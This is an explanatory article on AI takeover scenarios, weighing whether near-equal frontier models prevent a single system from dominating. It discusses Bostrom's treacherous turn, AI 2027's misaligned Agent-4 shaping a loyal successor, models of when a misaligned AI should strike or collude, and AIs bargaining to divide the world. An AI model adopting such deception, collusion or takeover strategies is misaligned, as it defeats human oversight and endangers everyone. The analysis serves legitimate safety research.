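# Near-equal frontier AI models and the scenario of takeover by a single system

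## The scenario of takeover by one AI system

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. In most early accounts, one project builds a single system whose abilities grow far beyond those of anything else, and by the time people understand what has happened, they can no longer stop it. Those accounts predate the rise of language models, the programs trained on text that power ChatGPT and its competitors. In 2026, several companies sell models of roughly equal ability, anyone can download models that are only months behind the best, and each of these models runs as a very large number of copies. Researchers disagree about how much this change has improved safety, if at all.

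The idea behind this scenario dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Two later works developed this idea into a detailed scenario. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how fast such a process would run and how many projects would take part. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out the stages of the takeover itself.

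### From self-improvement to a strike

In Bostrom's scenario, a research project builds a "seed AI", a system that can work on its own design. Programmers do most of the work at first, but the system does more as it improves. It eventually reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system itself. From then on, each improvement also makes the system better at improving itself.

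How fast an AI system can improve itself depends on the returns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, though he said he was not arguing by analogy. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to more than one further neutron, the reaction grows; if it leads to fewer, the reaction dies out. Physicists call this multiplication factor k, and Yudkowsky asked what k would be for intelligence, meaning how much additional ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. With k below 1, the process dies out because the easy improvements run out, and a million artificial geniuses accomplish only somewhat more than one. With k just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. With k well above 1, one system races ahead, provided the returns also arrive quickly. They might,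 since a system can rewrite its own software or acquire more computers without waiting for anyone to build a factory. The Chicago reactor of 1942 shows how much timing matters. It ran at k = 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes, which left time to shut it down. Without the small share of neutrons that arrive late, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

Bostrom expressed the process as a ratio:

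rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into the system, from whatever source, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work itself, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also worked through a case with faster growth, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Ability doubles every 18 months while people do the work, and improvement keeps getting easier in the same way after the crossover. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system's ability has grown a thousandfold. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom offered the case only as an illustration and conceded that nobody knew the real shape of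 the curve.

Yudkowsky noted that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends on its goals. The danger comes from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment need not involve malice, or even an obvious programming mistake. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can do this only by being helpful, and everyone is content with it. Once it can work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would fulfil the goal more completely, helpfulness is no longer the best means.

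If people could still switch the system off at that point, it would do better to conceal the discovery and keep being helpful. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn, in which the system cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its actual aims once nobody can resist. Developers testing a system in a closed environment would therefore see its behavior steadily improve whether or not it was misaligned.

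Such a system waits until it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world completely. It builds this lead covertly, by acquiring money, computing power, human helpers and new technology, and then acts openly. Bostrom sketched several versions of this last stage, some with new weapons and others through politics and finance, but he told readers not to dwell on the details, which he considered unknowable. The resulting world is unipolar, meaning that one agent holds decisive power, rather than multipolar, where several agents hold comparable power.

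### The five premises

Misaligned aims would give a system a reason to seek control, but the scenario relies on five premises to explain why it would succeed.

1. One project gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky assumed a small number of leading projects, the first of which makes some basic algorithmic improvement and keeps it to itself. A rival that trails by only seven days when self-improvement starts is hopelessly behind when it ends.
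2. The work happens in secret. The leading projects publish little, much as hedge funds keep their methods to themselves, and governments fail to notice or fail to act. Bostrom expected states to take over any project that they saw nearing success, but he would not rule out that they would miss it entirely.
3. Ability grows from roughly human to far beyond human in days or weeks. People have no time to respond with anything they had not prepared beforehand.
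4. The system acts as one agent, however many computers it runs on. Human conspirators have to fear each other: if sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty may later do the same to the other twenty-five. Bostrom argued that a unified AI would not have this problem, and would have no disgruntled employees to leak its plans either.
5. No comparable system exists to oppose it. Bostrom's takeover story starts from a superintelligence that "has as yet no peers", so the only opposition comes from humans and their ordinary tools.

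The scenario depends mostly on speed. If a system goes from human level to dominance in a week, a two-week lead is enough, secrecy hardly matters because news has no time to spread, and no rival can build a comparable system in time. Yudkowsky gave an extreme case, which he himself found implausible, in which some trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery and no competitor finds the same trick in that time. Without that speed, each of the other premises needs its own argument.

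### An old dispute

People disputed those premises from early on. In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length in blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson expected many systems to advance together by trading improvements.

Five years later Yudkowsky described his opponent's side, which he called an "extremely global" takeoff. In that scenario, AI designs become similar enough to exchange software and know-how. Selling an innovation is more profitable than keeping it secret, laggards catch up by using cheap knowledge, and a very large system has to split into parts with their own goals. Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected large returns on self-improvement. But he granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and that this had shifted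 his opinion. He added that a world of many trading AI systems could leave humans out, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

Bostrom was less committed to a single winner. He thought the outcome depended on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, and he gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes. He wrote that some people might hope for many AI systems that keep each other in check, and that such a world could also come about without anyone planning it. He did not expect it to be especially pleasant. He also thought it might not last, because a later technological leap could still give one of the surviving powers a decisive advantage.

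By the end of the 2010s, the objection to the single-system scenario had become common. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) had heard several times that it was very unrealistic for one AI to undergo an intelligence explosion by itself. He wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that a slower takeoff could end the same way.

### What language models brought instead

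OpenAI had a clear lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, and GPT-4 led that index for about a year. No later model has kept the lead for much more than three months, and in June 2026 the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart, well inside the margin of error. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or close to the highest ability reached so far. Such a model now normally has near-peers, which are models from other developers that trail it by weeks or months of progress. Some secrecy remains, because outsiders can rank only the models they can test, and a developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, or may never release it.

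Much of the competition involves models that anyone can download. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone with the files that contain the weights and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves and let customers send requests over the internet, so each company can watch how customers use its model, restrict it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights. Anyone can then run the model or train it further for their own purposes, and nobody can recall the downloads, so the developer can't shut the model down if it turns out to be dangerous. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China release strong models this way, and OpenAI and Google have released smaller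 ones. Yudkowsky's local takeoff assumed that projects could not easily use each other's software, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when developers publish their weights.

Followers catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimated that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the best closed ones. The top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. Followers can read published research, hire people away from the leader, and use distillation, which transfers part of a stronger model's ability by training another model on its outputs. Bostrom predicted that imitation would reduce any leader's advantage. He also pointed out that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries,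 so the speed at which followers close today's gaps does not guarantee that they could close larger ones.

One AI model can run as a very large number of copies at once, which makes it harder to say what counts as one system. Each copy, or instance, is a separate running session that uses the same weights. When thousands of people use a chatbot at the same time, each is dealing with a different copy, and a company can put hundreds of copies to work on one project. Bostrom expected something similar, reasoning that twice the money would buy twice the computers, which would run twice as many copies. Because the copies share their weights, they also share any aim or flaw that training produced. But each copy has its own task and its own record of the conversation, and by default cannot see what the others are doing. The older scenario assumed a design that remains one agent as it spreads over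 more hardware. With language models, it is unclear whether a million copies would behave as one agent or as a million, and the answer may depend on how people connect them.

There are four views on what this near-parity implies. The first is that rival systems of similar ability would help people detect and resist a misaligned system, making takeover less likely. The second is that the parity will not last, because once AI systems do most AI research, a lead of weeks could grow into a decisive one. The third is that rival systems would side with one another against people, so having several would offer little protection. The fourth, held by some researchers, is that people could lose control without a takeover by any one system, as competition pushes them to hand more and more decisions to AI. These views differ on whether systems of similar ability would exist when one capable system pursues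 aims that people reject, whether they would stop it, and whether stopping it would be enough to keep people in control.

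## The case that rival systems make takeover less likely

Hanson made an early version of this case in his debate with Yudkowsky. He guessed that AI might one day make the world economy double every week to every month, but he doubted that a single project could take that growth for itself.

### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an exchange that Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool makes tools that help it make better tools, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real attempt he knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would speed up the building of further tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed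 a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key insights, but useful tools also take thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Applying this to AI, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller parts and the knowledge it accumulates. If AI systems improve mostly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards and share much of what they have, the AI industry as a whole could grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. One project would need a rapid series of powerful insights about architecture to break away. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought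 this was nowhere near enough, because a system would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from weaker than one person to stronger than the whole world. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect all of that growth in a week. He imagined some years of development up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the system could build advanced nanotechnology.

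Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap shrinks when information leaks, when shared standards make the leaked information usable, and when competitors buy from one another. It grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past success makes the next success easier. Yudkowsky doubted that projects could share much, because AI designs in 2008 differed so widely. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge. He has turned out to be right, since the leading developers now train similar models with similar methods on similar data. That similarity helps followers keep up, but it also means the models may share flaws.

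Yudkowsky thought the weakest point of Hanson's case was that the AI systems could easily agree to cut people out, even if none outgrew the others. Hanson replied that AI systems would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would put those institutions at risk. His answer assumes the systems could not build separate institutions that leave people out.

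### Services instead of a single agent

Hanson's argument still allows for powerful agents, provided there are many of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to consist of agents at all. He pointed out that researchers had usually pictured a superintelligence as a mind with goals. Companies, by contrast, build systems that perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. Drexler called a wide enough collection of these "comprehensive AI services". One of the services is developing new services, so AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. The improvement happens across many tools and teams, and people choose what to build next.

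Drexler accepted that someone might build a dangerous agent, and he expected this to become easier over time. But the agent would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services, some of which people could use against it. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, it would therefore always have peers.

People could also use the services to check each other. Several systems could propose competing solutions to a problem while others compete to find flaws in them. Drexler considered collusion between the systems fragile. To guard against it, he recommended using systems that differ in ability, knowledge and role, and giving the critics no memory of earlier rounds so that they cannot reward past cooperation.

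Drexler wrote that such services would bring "ample risks" of their own, because they would also help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. Language models fit only part of his picture. Companies sell them as services, but the services come from a few very general models rather than the many specialized systems he imagined, and developers are turning these models into agents. If the system that proposes a solution and the system that criticizes it are copies of one model, they may have the same blind spot or the same hidden aim.

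### Watching the leader and joining against it

If several AI systems have similar ability and one is misaligned, the others could keep it in check, as long as most of the capable ones are on the side of the people who run them. Human societies similarly mostly keep people who would gladly harm others in check, because the majority cooperates and attacking is not vastly easier than defending.

Competition also increases the number of people looking for flaws in AI systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on decentralized AI, argues that a single organization usually puts less effort into red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) than a whole industry would, so a deceptive system has a better chance of fooling it. Competitors, customers and academics have different habits and different reasons to be suspicious.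 However, they can only examine what a developer lets them use, so they would miss a misaligned model that the developer kept internal.

To take over alone, a misaligned system would need a head start, good returns on self-improvement, and the ability to double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. With a doubling time of a year, a three-month lead makes the leader only about 19% better. Training a new model has recently taken three to six months, so a leader a few months ahead can complete perhaps one or two rounds before its competitors begin theirs.

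The system would then have to use its ability to gain control over the others before they caught up. Doing this through politics would be slow because elections are years apart, and earning enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably also take more than a few months. Sabotaging the rivals' AI development would be faster, but those rivals would have AI of nearly the same ability guarding their computers.

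A system could also become dominant more slowly, without a breakthrough. A larger AI operation earns more, buys more computers and so grows faster. A small lead might therefore compound until nobody could challenge it. Internal conflicts slow human empires and companies as they grow, but they might be much less of a problem among copies of one model.

Weaker systems could stop such a system by forming a coalition. In strategy games like *Civilization*, the strongest player can defeat any one of the others, so the others join forces while they still can. A leader with a strength of 30 would beat any one of four rivals with a strength of 20 each, but would lose to all four together. An AI with a modest lead would be in the same position, and no single system would take over as long as the weaker ones kept allying against whichever was strongest.

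The analogy makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Players in a game can see who is winning, talk instantly, and care about little besides the result, while historical states communicated more slowly and had other priorities. AI developers can't see each other's internal models, so they might not notice in time that a coalition was necessary. A coalition would also protect people only if its members wanted to protect them. The same balance of power that holds back a misaligned system would also prevent a well-behaved one from removing its misaligned rivals, so the world might have to live with some misaligned systems indefinitely.

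### Second chances

If the first very capable system takes over the world, people get only one attempt at giving it acceptable aims. If it can't take over and its aims turn out to be unacceptable, its developer can study what went wrong and train a better model, and other developers can avoid the same mistake.

People learned to handle language models by trial and error, as in most engineering. Hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw what kind of system GPT-4 would be, and researchers who had to align it without having seen a similar model would almost certainly have failed. In practice, researchers were able to work on several weaker models first, and they found methods that work reasonably well. This can continue only if failures are visible. If a system behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, its developers see no failures to correct.

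Releasing models to the public makes more failures visible. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that the public has often found problems soon after a release that extensive internal testing had missed, by using the model in ways no tester had imagined. Public use also gives governments and ordinary people a fairly accurate idea of what AI can do while it still cannot do the most dangerous things. In the single-system scenario, nobody outside the project gets that experience.

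Hanson made a related point in a comment to Yudkowsky that if a system's rise took two years and outsiders could see it after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Competition has made this harder, because a company that hides its best model gives up income while its rivals sell theirs. Some companies may still accept that loss to use the model for their own AI research.

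### Giving the defenders AI as well

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the following years. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

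Buterin roughly estimated how much defenses could slow the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might reduce transmission by a factor of four, tests that detect infection within hours by another factor of three, and modest help for the immune system by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, which he thought would be enough to stop any existing airborne disease, even measles. An engineered disease could be worse than measles, and Buterin accepted that a biological war waged by AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But the defense doesn't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

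Buterin's argument has three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security and be independent of the leading system. That system must not be able to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking them. It also must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To help meet the third condition, he proposed giving people their own AI systems to check what they read and hear. Someone targeted by a highly capable manipulator would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less capable.

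Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody in the scenario's darker ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he helped write. But he thought that a friendly AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, perhaps because the stronger system would think of a strategy that the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the period of fastest progress and at least one of them had an aligned system. He considered this unlikely because he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back more than three months.

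The gaps between the best models in 2026 would mostly pass Kokotajlo's three-month test, but they are weak evidence about the gaps during a much faster period of progress. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Tom Davidson questioned the test, arguing that building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years, so defenders who were six months behind could still respond. If he is right, how quickly the leading AI can get things built matters more than how quickly it can think.

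In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski raised the further difficulty that AI would design the defensive technology too, and if the best systems are working together against people, they can design it badly. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defenses and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, this would be a reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo was doubtful, pointing out that companies today can fund many impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would limit their own power, and that outsiders seldom agree on whether this proves bad intentions. The check would also stop working once human experts could no longer recognize the best ideas.

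### The case against choosing a winner

Buterin thought the world could become less safe if one careful project got far ahead and stayed there, as some people who fear misaligned AI recommend. If that project's system turned out to be misaligned, he argued, nobody would have the means to oppose it. He therefore wanted AI technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, though he did not think this justified developing the most capable models faster. Kokotajlo shared his worry about relying on a single dominant AI and preferred international regulation. He insisted, however, that the most powerful systems must always be aligned, and that only the weaker ones could perhaps be misaligned without disaster.

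*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds several dangers that do not require a misaligned AI. One organization with control over the most powerful AI could permanently impose its values on everyone. Such power would attract ruthless people, and some of them would rise to the top. The organization's computers would be a single point of failure and an obvious target for thieves and extortionists. States with nuclear weapons might also start a war by attacking first if they believed that a rival project was about to gain control of the world. The essay adds that unchecked central power has often gone together with totalitarian rule. That evidence concerns human rulers, so it is more relevant to who should control AI than to whether people can control it.

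The essay concedes that a world with many powerful AI systems also has serious problems. More people could get help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, some system might always be attempting a takeover, and competitors might get stuck in situations that harm all of them. The essay argues only that people have given the alternative too little thought, and doesn't try to prove that these dangers are smaller.

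### Would a misaligned system have to act too early?

The most worrying misaligned system is one that can cooperate for years until it is certain to win. Competition might discourage it from waiting. If other developers keep releasing new systems with different aims, a stronger one may overtake it. A new version of the same model is also a threat, since the developer may have changed its aims. The system's best option might therefore be to act while it is still weak, but the attempt would probably fail and would warn everyone.

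A simple model shows when this holds. Assume that only one system can end up in control, and that all contenders have an equal chance in the final struggle among themselves:

chance of ending up in control = chance of defeating people ÷ number of contenders

Suppose a system begins as the only contender, with a 1% chance of defeating people. If that chance doubles every year and the number of contenders grows by half every year, then after six years the system has a 64% chance against people and about ten rivals. Its overall chance has risen to 5.6%, so waiting was worthwhile. If the two growth rates are swapped, waiting six years reduces its chance from 1% to less than 0.2%, so it does best to act immediately.

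This gives the systems that improve most slowly the strongest reason to rebel immediately. People would then see a series of clumsy, failed attempts and could strengthen their defenses after each one. Misaligned systems would also have a motive to expose each other, because an informer gains people's trust and removes a competitor.

But the model leaves out bargaining. Two systems that want different things could agree to divide the world in proportion to their strength, say 70 to 30, and both might prefer this to a fight that either could lose. They could then pool their knowledge and wait together. Such a deal is hard to keep if nobody can enforce it and striking first gives a large advantage, so some alliances would collapse, but others might last long enough to defeat people.

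A more serious problem for the argument is that a system might be able to shape its successor. Developers already use language models to produce training data for later models, and Demski noted that such data can make one AI behave like another. A system that could pass on its aims would lose little by being replaced. It could keep cooperating while each new version gained more power to pursue those aims. The warnings would therefore come mainly from systems that can neither bargain nor influence what replaces them, and the absence of attempted rebellions would not show that all AIs are aligned.

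People would also have to act on the warnings, and Yudkowsky, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, doubted that they would. He asked why nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

### What has to be true

Rival systems protect against takeover only if leads stay short while AI is speeding up AI research. Buterin told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that steady exponential growth would preserve the ratios between competitors, but growth faster than that would widen even a slight lead.

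The systems also have to fail independently. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same flawed training method and the flaw decides the outcome, the chance is 1 in 5, and adding a sixth developer who uses that method would not lower it.

Finally, defense has to keep up with attack, which requires more than defenders having an equally good AI. A model can design an air filter in an afternoon, but people still have to install the filters in millions of buildings before a disease arrives.

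## The case that one system could still pull ahead

A six-week lead over other AI developers matters much more if the leader needs one month to become far more capable than everyone else than if it needs ten years. Bostrom based his case for a single winner on how the lead compares with the length of this takeoff. As Katja Grace (2014) summarized it in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on his book, a faster takeoff turns the same head start into a bigger gap in ability. In the technology races Bostrom looked at, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind, so a takeoff of days or weeks would probably produce one winner, while one that lasted decades would probably produce several.

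A head start can decide the outcome even if the second project begins its own takeoff before the first has finished. Bostrom imagined two projects that each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the crossover and three months of much faster progress after it. One starts six months before the other, so when it finishes, its rival is still three months from the crossover. If the lead were six weeks, the takeoff would have to last twelve weeks instead of a year to give the same result.

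In a reply for Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, like Hanson, expected new technologies to spread, and added that a small group with an advantage still does less research than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion would need a factor of about 100, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened this objection to one group pulling ahead. Christiano also accepted that a sudden change could give one group a decisive advantage. If AI research quickly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

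### Kokotajlo's argument from history

People who agree with Christiano often expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that view in a 2019 essay and still gave a single project at least a 30% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo's evidence came mostly from military history. Steamships with iron hulls had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon outclassed those too. In a battle between fighter planes built thirty years apart, the newer planes would keep shooting down the older ones until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state did so because none got that far ahead of the other great powers. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead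 of between about four months and three years is equivalent to a 30-year lead, and technology companies have had leads of that length.

He also thought a company could keep such a lead. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If research speeds up more than spying does, the leader can get further ahead before its secrets leak.

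Readers disputed the analogies. Kokotajlo had imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910, and one reader answered that the German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough. The United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan but still suffered a political defeat. Starting size also matters, because a great power begins within a few doublings of the whole world's strength, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year is about seventeen doublings away.

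Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with far less than a thousandth of its resources and ruled it three years later. Cortés had help from many local rebels, and European diseases killed much of the population. In a comment on Grace's notes, Kokotajlo argued that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

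The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo himself, who wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that his original argument was wrong ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas only the leader has and the time a follower needs to catch up. If the leader has 10 secret ideas and the follower gains 40 ideas a year, the lead is three months. If research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 400 ideas a year, and the same 10 secrets give a lead of only nine days. The leader would then need 100 secrets to stay three months ahead.

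The leader could accumulate those secrets if every project relied on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time becomes much smaller.

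The argument now depends on how much of the world's progress the leader makes itself and keeps secret. Kokotajlo thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. When a reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas instead of time, he said it might. If so, a constant gap in time would still favor the leader, because three months of research at ten times today's pace equals two and a half years at today's.

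### Attack, defense and lag

How big a lead has to be also depends on what the leader can do with it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem: if at least one AI seeks power, how likely is it that a single one will end up dominant? Their simplest model compares three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. Defense time is how long the rival needs to protect itself, and lag is how much later the rival gets started. One system wins if

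attack time < lag + defense time

The leader therefore wins whenever attacking is quicker than defending, even against a rival that started at the same moment. It also wins whenever the attack takes less time than the lag. A single winner is almost certain if the lag is about 60 days, the attack takes 6 days and the defense takes 3. The probability of a single winner drops to about 0.3% if the lag is about 15 days, the attack takes 30 days and the defense still takes 3.

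Nobody knows how quick attacks and defenses would actually be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expected attacks to be quicker, partly because an attacker on a computer system needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, but they said defenses might be quicker if defenders invest enough to find most of the flaws. The short lags between today's leading systems help prevent a takeover only if attacks are slow, as Davidson expects.

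The length of the takeoff does not affect the outcome in this model because both systems go through it, whereas in Bostrom's example it was decisive. The two differ because the model assumes that a completed defense works against any attacker, however capable. If a superintelligence could get through defenses that a human-level system had built, the length of the takeoff would matter again.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also considered systems that choose whether to attack. In their model, having more rivals discourages attacks, since an attacker must defeat them all to gain sole control. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because a system that attacks instead of defending itself could lose everything to a stronger one. Both conditions fit the current race, but the systems in the model meet only once and never bargain.

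### How *AI 2027* gets to one dominant system

*AI 2027* describes in detail how one developer could pull ahead. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. The factor rises to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September, when 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 make a year's algorithmic progress every week.

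AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain keeps its best models internal. In July 2027, its US competitors release models that approach the one OpenBrain had in January, but by then OpenBrain is doing research at ten times the normal speed. The competitors ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president already supports the company. China gets closer by stealing an earlier model, and by September it is only two months behind. But it has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, and at OpenBrain's September pace, two months of progress equal about eight years of research without AI.

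Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned. It handles much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its computer security, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. To get this far, it only has to gain the trust of the leading company, not defeat the others. When OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of what it is doing and ask to stop using Agent-4, others object that a pause could give China the lead.

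The numbers are forecasts, and the authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. They also expected diminishing returns. If human researchers would exhaust a line of research in five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would exhaust it in a few weeks. Followers could then catch up unless the leader had found a new approach.

In July 2025, the *AI 2027* team pushed back its median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming of a top company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, by a year and a half. The team still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November, it clarified that 2027 had been its most likely year for human-level AI when it published the scenario, and that its median estimates had been somewhat later. OpenBrain's large initial lead in the scenario also looks doubtful now. The team's sequel,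 *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind.

### Turning a lead into lasting power

A small lead can compound through reinvested income, even without a sudden jump in ability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models this for two competing economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. In the model, experience from wider use of the AI also helps improve it. In one simulation, these effects were strong enough that the leader kept pulling away over 20 years, even though its AI was only about as productive as a human worker and its technical advantage would otherwise have faded quickly. In another, the effects were weak and the follower caught up.

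Sytsma also found that a follower's response works much better while the gap is still small. The simulations show that lasting dominance is possible, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is, because nobody has historical data on the strength of several of the most important effects. They also assume that AI reliably does what its owners want. If it didn't, the economic advantage could serve the AI's own aims instead.

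Government support could speed this up. In *AI 2027*, US officials draw up plans to seize the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Alexander argued in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that governments would face intense pressure to step in once AI mastered hacking. He expected them to treat AI companies somewhat like uranium miners, without fully nationalizing them.

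A government can also tax the whole economy to fund a project that sells nothing, which removes much of the commercial pressure to share technology. Christiano agreed that a major state could pull ahead and win a war, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered in his review that a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI, might take over a government through lobbying and political activism instead of fighting it. But a government that feared a private monopoly could also keep the race close by forcing the leader to share its technology or limit its growth.

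Leaders can also hold their competitors back. Kokotajlo noted that big companies lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out, and that the best-known project attracts staff and investors most easily. States can sabotage rival projects. In *AI 2027*, the United States tries to sabotage China's main AI project but does little damage, because China has already disconnected the project's computers from outside networks. Sabotage may therefore work poorly against a rival that expects it.

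Mergers would reduce the number of competitors without conflict. In the scenario, China's companies combine their best researchers and much of their computing power in one national project because they can't keep up separately. In the darker ending, the American and Chinese AI systems also agree to build a common successor, Consensus-1. Even an alliance against the leader could produce a single winner, because if the weaker companies pool everything they have and overtake it, there may be nobody left to restrain their joint project.

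### Why the number of companies may not matter

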